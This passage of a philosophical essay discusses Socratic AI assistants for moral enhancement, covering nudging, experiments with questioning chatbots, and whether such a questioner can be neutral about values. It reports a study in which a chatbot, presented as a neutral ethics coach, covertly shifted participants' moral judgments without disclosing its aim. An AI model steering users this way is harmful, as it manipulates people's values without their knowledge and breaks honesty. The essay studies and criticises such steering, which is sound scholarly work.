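Lara later revised this view with Rodríguez-López, in a proposal for "Socratic nudges" that Landes and colleagues discuss. They now hold that the threat to autonomy is manipulation, not bypassing reflection in itself. A man who always takes the nearest food is no less autonomous if a canteen manager put the fruit closest to him than if it was there by chance. A nudge may be manipulative if it pushes people towards aims that are not their own, is covert or is hard to resist. It is transparent enough if an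 attentive person could work out its purpose without much effort. Klincewicz's robots are no longer acceptable by these standards, because Stoicism is one particular view of how to live.

Lara and Deckers accept nudges that remind a user of earlier statements she has contradicted, or show a coloured light when she is too tired to decide well. The assistant could also remind her of her commitments to help her overcome procrastination, and report her progress to build her confidence. Although doubt is part of the Socratic method, they reject questions with hidden framings that push her towards it, because she would notice the framing too late to answer differently. They also reject virtual reality scenes that work by overwhelming her with compassion.

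This test is better than the old one, which could not distinguish a harmless reminder from a concealed trick, because both can work without reflection. But some of the accepted nudges barely pass it. The assistant could tell a user how she compares with other people only when the comparison is favourable, and she may not realise that it withholds the unfavourable ones. It could also stress the authority of its sources to make her reconsider a fixed opinion, which invites the deference that questioning was supposed to avoid. The authors admit that resistance varies from person to person, so the assistant would have to study a user's psychology before trying to motivate her.

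### From judgment to action

Nadia may decide that she ought to confront Tom and then keep putting it off. Landes and colleagues would not call her morally enhanced, because they define enhancement as improving people's motives for doing what they ought to do. Lara and Deckers designed their assistant to train judgment, and Lara grants that neither SocrAI nor a human teacher using its method acts directly on motives.

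Lara replies that a convincing argument can itself arouse desires and emotions, and expects it to motivate people more when they have worked for the conclusion and regard it as theirs. Landes and colleagues likewise expect Socratic questioning to improve motives indirectly, by making people more sensitive to features of a situation that they would have ignored. These expectations are plausible, but neither paper tests them. A sense of ownership would also strengthen Nadia's resolve even if she had decided to keep quiet.

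Lara adds that people may find a machine's arguments more motivating than a teacher's because they trust the machine more. Many believe that machines lack human failings, and SocrAI could earn further trust by explaining where its information comes from. It would also behave more predictably than a person. But if Nadia accepts an objection because SocrAI is reliable, she is deferring to it.

Landes and colleagues try to avoid this by separating authority from legitimacy. In their example, Sonja laughs when Rahij jokingly asks whether she ran the right statistical tests, but she goes back and checks when a colleague trained in statistics asks the same thing. The colleague's expertise makes the question worth her time, but she still finds the answer herself, and SocrAI needs this kind of trust.

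Krügel and colleagues told some participants that advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a moral advisor. Among those who followed advice that included an argument, ChatGPT scored lower for moral authority, at 2.79 against 3.19 on a scale from 0 to 6. Yet its advice was about as influential as the moral advisor's. People can apparently defer to a machine without thinking much of its authority, so presenting SocrAI as a humble midwife would not be enough to prevent deference. Letting users check its sources would help them verify facts, but they would still have to judge for themselves whether an objection was any good.

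Lara concedes that only people willing to examine their lives would take part. This is a further problem because the assistant depends on that willingness but does not create it.

### Experiments with questioning machines

The available experiments test parts of Lara's fourth premise, mostly outside ethics. In *When Machines Join the Moral Circle*, Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2026) had 217 university students discuss in groups of three whether a driverless car should protect its passenger, protect pedestrians or treat all lives equally. Some groups were all human. In others, two students talked to a GPT-5 agent posing as a third, and most did not realise it was an AI. The agent either supported the students' ideas and sought consensus, or questioned their ideas and raised alternatives.

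Jin and colleagues measured the proportion of each student's claims that included a reason or a qualification. It averaged 0.86 with the supportive agent, 0.77 with the questioning agent and 0.76 in the all-human groups. Only the supportive agent's difference from the all-human groups was statistically significant.

This is mildly discouraging for Lara, who wanted the machine to be emotionally cold. But the questioning agent was a sceptical contrarian, more like the Socrates who annoyed people than the one who helped them work out their own ideas. The supportive agent did not simply supply answers, so the experiment did not compare questions with answers. The discussion lasted only ten minutes, and the complexity of the justifications students wrote afterwards did not differ reliably between conditions.

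In *Thinking Is Not Writing*, Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2026) tested a Socratic chatbot called MAIKE with 65 students from four Swiss secondary schools. The group's earlier Socratic chatbot, described in *Enhancing Critical Thinking in Education by means of a Socratic Chatbot* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2024), had been tested only with a simulated student. In the new experiment, students wrote an essay on whether using AI changes what it means to learn, then revised it with either MAIKE or a simpler chatbot. MAIKE looked for weaknesses in the essay's argument and asked about them one at a time. Both chatbots used the same language model and were told not to provide answers.

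The analysis excluded three students who barely engaged with the task, mostly going off topic, trying to hack the chatbot or asking it to write the essay. Among the rest, 56% of messages to MAIKE were about ideas, compared with 44% of messages to the simpler chatbot. When Favero and colleagues counted only messages about ideas or about wording and mechanics, the average student's share of messages about ideas was 62% with MAIKE and 48% with the simpler chatbot. That difference was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for testing several outcomes (p = 0.087). About 40% of students improved their essay scores, and gains tended to be larger when students used ideas from the conversation in their revisions. Because both chatbots withheld answers, the experiment compares structured questioning with ordinary tutoring.

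Favero and colleagues cite two studies that come closer to comparing questions with answers. Danry and colleagues found that people identified logically flawed statements more accurately when an AI framed its feedback as questions than when it gave explanations. Namaziandost and Teng reported larger gains in critical thinking and argumentation with a Socratic agent than with a generic chatbot or no AI. Both results support the idea that questioning trains people to reason. However, Nadia also had to recognise that the clients' loss mattered, and a person who is good at spotting fallacies may still fail to recognise this.

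There is even less evidence on how users respond to such tools. Preliminary feedback on a prototype writing aid, *Critical Inker* (2026), suggests that its Socratic chatbot prompted some reflection but sometimes asked about points that users thought they had already covered.

None of these experiments measured lasting moral skill after people stopped using the assistant. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) followed people for two weeks but measured changes in their moral ratings, not their skill. A suitable trial would randomly assign people to a questioner, an advisor that gives reasons, or an advisor that gives only verdicts. After some months, the researchers would remove the assistants and give everyone unfamiliar moral problems. Judges who did not know which assistant each person had used would assess the reasoning, and the researchers would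 record whether people acted on their conclusions.

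## Whether a questioner can be neutral about values

The judges in such a trial could score people's reasoning without deciding which moral conclusions are right. Lara wants SocrAI to treat its users the same way. It would have coded rules for reasoning, which Lara calls procedural standards, but no substantive values, which are claims about what is good or right. Lara leaves these out to protect users' autonomy. If a designer's values guided the whole conversation, the values a user ended up with would not really be her own. Lara also expects a machine to be more neutral than a human teacher, provided nobody tampers with it, because it lacks the biased emotions that evolution gave people.

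### Standards for reasoning well

Lara draws partly on an approach from Schaefer and Savulescu's *Procedural Moral Enhancement* (2016), which aims to make people more likely to reach correct moral conclusions without first deciding which conclusions are correct. Anyone who judged people by their conclusions would have to assume answers to the questions those people were trying to settle, and show that those answers were reliable.

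Schaefer and Savulescu start from a 1951 paper by John Rawls, who defined "competent judges" by their abilities rather than their opinions. They adapt Rawls's list into six features: logical competence, understanding of concepts, knowledge of facts, openness to changing one's mind, empathy and avoidance of bias. For example, someone may believe that all corrupt politicians deserve punishment, that her favourite politician is mildly corrupt, and that he should go unpunished. Logic requires her to give up one of these beliefs but doesn't determine which one.

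SocrAI's standards for logic, concepts and facts match three of Schaefer and Savulescu's six features, and the cognitive empathy that Lara added in 2021 matches a fourth. Schaefer and Savulescu also leave out sympathy, because wanting to relieve someone's suffering is already a moral commitment.

Bias is the hardest feature to define neutrally. Schaefer and Savulescu define it as letting irrelevant factors affect a moral judgment, but to call race irrelevant is to make a moral claim. They therefore offer a second definition, under which a person is biased only if she relies on factors she herself considers irrelevant. This definition is neutral, but it means that a racist who considers race relevant is not biased. Schaefer and Savulescu think such people are rare, and that most racism today goes against the racist's own standards. They still prefer the first definition, though they admit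 it makes some substantive assumptions.

### Consistent people with bad values

The sophists were professional teachers in ancient Greece, and Plato portrays some of them as training people to win arguments whether or not they were right. Lara considers the objection that SocrAI would do the same. Without a substantive value to measure progress by, one could only say that a user had got better at arguing.

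Klincewicz (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Means to Moral Enhancement*, raised a related problem for Savulescu and Maslen's advisor. In his example, a white American called John sees a police officer verbally abusing a Chinese person and does not report it, because he is prejudiced against Chinese people. John then gets the advisor and tells it that he cares a great deal about justice and benevolence. It advises him to report the officer, but he still does nothing, because he thinks Chinese people do not count in such situations. Klincewicz concludes that a machine should itself argue for moral conclusions, using theories such as Kantianism or utilitarianism.

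Volkman and Gabriels also worry about making people "more consistently wrong", but they think this worry is easy to overstate. It depends on the assumption that some people's values are so bad that clarity, consistency and knowledge would not help them.

A Socratic questioner would have a better chance with John than the advisor does. It would ask him why it matters that the victim is Chinese. If he answered with a false claim about Chinese people, it could correct him. If he said that ancestry matters in itself, it could ask whether it would be acceptable for other people to abuse him because of his own ancestry. John might find this hard to answer, but he could also reply, without contradicting himself, that his ancestry is superior.

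Schaefer and Savulescu discuss a case in which better reasoning might do harm. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn thinks he ought to return his friend Jim to slavery, but sympathy stops him. If Huck were a better reasoner, he might dismiss his sympathy as a bias and turn Jim in. Schaefer and Savulescu reply that better knowledge would undermine the racist beliefs behind slavery, and that empathy would make Huck take Jim's suffering fully into account. They add that removing a contradiction rids a person of a set of beliefs that could not all be true. They count this as an improvement unless people systematically give up the wrong belief.

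Resolving contradictions improves people's moral beliefs on average only if they usually give up the worse belief. Huck believes that he ought to obey the slave laws, which is wrong, and that he ought to protect Jim, which is right. If he resolves the conflict, he will be right about both or wrong about both. If these outcomes are equally likely, he will on average be right about one of the two, as he was before. Knowledge and empathy, rather than consistency itself, might lead people to give up the worse belief.

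Lara answers the sophist objection by arguing that requiring consistency, clear concepts and true premises already excludes many widely accepted moral positions. The remaining positions would be demanding and specific. Several may conflict, but Lara accepts this and thinks a user can work out her own values more easily when she sees the full range of defensible options. Lara does not say which positions these standards would exclude.

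An egoist is a good test of this reply. Suppose that Tom, who claims his private dinners as client meals, thinks everyone ought to do whatever is best for themselves. SocrAI asks whether fraud is best for him, since he could lose his job. He responds by reducing his claims to amounts that auditors ignore. SocrAI then asks whether the clients ought to cheat him too. He says they should if they can, and that he will try to stop them. His answer is consistent, just as a chess player can know her opponent's best move and hope he misses it. Tom then puts on the headset and learns exactly how the clients feel, which helps him avoid making them suspicious. He has now met the standards for facts, concepts, logic and empathy, but he still commits fraud, and does so more carefully than before.

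Lara also requires that moral values be justifiable from an impersonal point of view that gives equal consideration to everyone's beliefs and interests. Lara treats this as a formal feature of morality, but it can mean two things. If Tom only has to apply the same principle to everyone, he already does. If he has to give the clients' interests the same weight as his own, the requirement excludes him, but it is then a substantive value, and the one he rejects. That reading would also count against Nadia, who thinks friendship gives her a reason to put Tom's interests before those of strangers.

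Lara could answer that egoism is not a moral position. Even if that is right, SocrAI would have helped Tom. But consistent egoists are probably rare. Many people who cheat think cheating is wrong but make an exception for themselves, and questions about consistency can reveal this. Lara's reply therefore works for many ordinary users, though not for people whose bad values are consistent with each other.

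### Values inside the standards

Some of the assistant's standards also favour particular moral views. It demands a higher criterion whenever a user appeals to happiness in one case and to respect for persons in another. The British philosopher W. D. Ross would have rejected this demand. He thought people have several basic duties, such as keeping promises, repaying kindness and not harming others, and that no formula settles every conflict between them. On this view, Nadia can have duties to both Tom and the clients, and use her judgment to decide which duty matters more here.

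Ross's position contains no contradiction, so logic alone doesn't require him to supply a higher criterion. Demanding one favours theories with a single principle, such as utilitarianism. The assistant could avoid this by asking what difference between two cases explains the user's different judgments, since a pluralist like Ross can answer that.

The warning about departing from common sense or the law is not neutral either. In a country where almost everyone eats meat, a vegetarian would get the warning but her neighbours would not. An opponent of slavery in 1800 would have got it too. Even if the warning only made dissenters think harder, it would give them extra work, and some might give up. This is awkward for Lara and Deckers, who object to machines that would preserve the moral opinions of their time. A fairer assistant would also give people with conventional opinions the strongest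 objections to those opinions.

Another criticism, suggested in *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, is that the emphasis on logical rigour may favour cognitivism, the view that moral judgments are beliefs that can be true or false, and so limit the role of emotions in moral thinking. An assistant that rewards good arguments may undervalue a feeling that its user cannot defend with one, such as the feeling that led Huck to protect Jim. The demand for consistency is not much of a problem, because people who think moral judgments express attitudes can also want their attitudes to fit together.

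Socratic questioning also assumes that people should examine their values. Someone who thinks a good person obeys scripture without question would disagree. Lara is open about this, since the case for SocrAI starts from the value of autonomy. SocrAI could at most be neutral between the values people might hold after reflection.

### How a fair question can steer

Even an assistant with perfect standards would have to choose what to ask. Suppose Nadia says she will not report Tom. SocrAI could ask how she would explain her silence to the clients who paid for his dinners, or how she would explain a report to Tom, who did her work for weeks while she was ill. Both questions are relevant and based on facts, and neither contains a moral claim. But the first makes her more likely to report him and the second less likely.

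The rules of logic do not determine which question to ask. SocrAI could ask both, but it could also ask about Tom's family, Nadia's other colleagues or her own job, and it has to stop somewhere.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Yue Teng and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong deliberately had a chatbot choose its points selectively. Their 53 participants read eight short scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, and rated how immoral each was from 1 to 9. After each of four scenarios, they discussed it with the chatbot for five minutes. The researchers described the chatbot in its instructions as an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach with neutral position" but told it to shift the participant's rating without revealing the direction. After the other four, participants talked to a control chatbot about non-moral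 subjects, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. They rated each scenario again right after the conversation, and 47 of them rated the scenarios again about two weeks later.

If the first rating was below 5, the persuading chatbot tried to raise it by drawing attention to things like foreseeable harm and the duties of a person's role. If the rating was above 5, the chatbot tried to lower it by bringing up motives, pressures and whether the harm could be undone. If it was 5, the direction was random. The chatbot was instructed to present these points through questions and comparisons, without judging the participant.

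The mean ratings below come from the 26 participants whom the chatbot pushed in both directions and who completed the follow-up.

| Condition | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot pushed for a stricter judgment | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot pushed for a more lenient judgment | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Control chatbot | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

Among all 47 participants who returned, ratings in the lenient condition fell from 7.48 to 6.98 and then to 6.81. Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues infer from this that people did not notice the steering, although the evidence is only indirect.

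The sample was small, and the persuading chatbot nearly always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale. Extreme ratings tend to become less extreme when people repeat them, an effect called regression to the mean. Teng and colleagues checked for this using control scenarios whose ratings had also started high or low. Those ratings did not change significantly straight after the conversation, so regression does not explain the immediate effect. But by the follow-up two weeks later, ratings of the control scenarios that started high had fallen. Ratings in the lenient condition held steady over that period, which the researchers take as evidence of lasting persuasion. Regression could still account for part of the remaining difference from the first ratings.

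A bigger limitation is that the experiment had no sincere Socratic questioner to compare with, since the control chatbot did not discuss the scenarios. A sincere questioner who raised points that people had overlooked might also have moved extreme ratings towards the middle. The experiment therefore shows that a chatbot can steer people while appearing neutral, but not that sincere questioning also steers them.

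A language model might steer users even if its designer did not intend it to. In *Limitations of Computational Morality*, Florian Richter warns that the ethical assumptions in artificial moral advisors usually go unstated, so users and developers may both be unaware of them. Richter cites a 2026 study by Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl, which found that newer versions of ChatGPT mainly give utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas. This undermines Lara's expectation that a machine would be more neutral than a teacher.

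Richter gives the example of cutting expensive treatments for elderly people to save a health system money. This can make sense to a utilitarian, but someone who thinks people of all ages deserve equal respect will object. A questioner with utilitarian leanings might ask about the savings and never ask about respect. The finding about ChatGPT concerns its answers, however, and a model that gives utilitarian answers may still ask balanced questions if instructed to. Any leaning matters more when people trust the machine, and Richter cites a 2025 study by Dillion and colleagues in which people considered a language model more trustworthy than a human ethics expert.

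Developers can change a model's leanings, but then they have to choose new ones. Richter describes a 2023 experiment in which Ganguli and colleagues adjusted how a language model matched gendered pronouns to occupations. They could make it treat men and women equally, or make it reflect the actual share of women in each occupation. People who want a neutral model could reasonably ask for either.

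### Which values the machine should have

Lara thinks SocrAI should have no substantive values. This lets people with very different convictions use the same assistant, but it leaves SocrAI with no grounds for objecting to Tom. Its standards and choice of questions can also still reflect values without anyone noticing.

Volkman and Gabriels object that Socrates had a point of view and was "a philosopher, not a neutral librarian". They propose a set of AI mentors with different values, each trained in a different tradition, so that a user could talk to a virtual Epictetus or a virtual Confucius and watch them argue with each other. They model this on science, where individual researchers favour their own hypotheses and rely on others to expose their biases. Developers could add the mentors one at a time. In 2023, Volkman and Gabriels thought existing technology might be enough, since GPT-3,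 trained on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, had produced text that experts on Dennett often mistook for his own.

The main advantage of separate mentors is that their values are visible. If a utilitarian mentor asked Nadia how much the clients had lost, and a Confucian one asked what she owed a friend, she would know why each had chosen that question. A simpler way to get some of this benefit is to have a single assistant state which moral view lies behind each question. Nadia could then ask for a question based on a different view.

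Volkman and Gabriels admit that a bewildering array of perspectives may make moral improvement harder, though they think philosophy should make things harder. Users may also talk only to the mentors they already agree with. Someone has to decide which traditions to include and how faithfully to represent them. A virtual Aristotle, for example, could defend slavery, as the real one did, or omit that view. And if all the mentors ran on the same language model, they might share its leanings despite their different vocabularies.

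The remaining option is to use the user's own values, as Savulescu and Maslen proposed, but have the machine infer them. In *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, Giubilini, Savulescu and three colleagues propose a language model called iSAGE, short for "individualized System for Applied Guidance in Ethics". It would learn from material that the user selects, such as her messages, her reflections on ethical questions and records of her behaviour. It would then describe what her past choices suggest about her priorities, and give its reasons and level of confidence. In their example, Alex cares about her family, but her new job keeps her away from them. iSAGE detects from her calendar and email that she visits them less often, and points out that career seems to have become more important to her over the past year, so that she can decide whether she wants that.

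This suits people whose values change or who do not know what their values are. But iSAGE needs very private information, so its designers suggest keeping the model on the user's own device. They also worry that users might lose confidence in their own judgment. For example, an environmentalist who learns how far she falls short might give up. A prediction about someone's character might also come true because she believes it. The proposal is theoretical, and as of 2024, nobody had tested such a system for moral guidance.

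Richter objects that advisors of this kind may mainly affirm what users already prefer, whereas people need resistance to develop critical judgment. The objection is only partly fair to iSAGE, which would point out when a user's conduct differs from her stated values. For example, it could show John that he ignores injustice when the victim is Chinese. But John could resolve the conflict by deciding he cares less about justice than he had said, and iSAGE would then update its record of his values.
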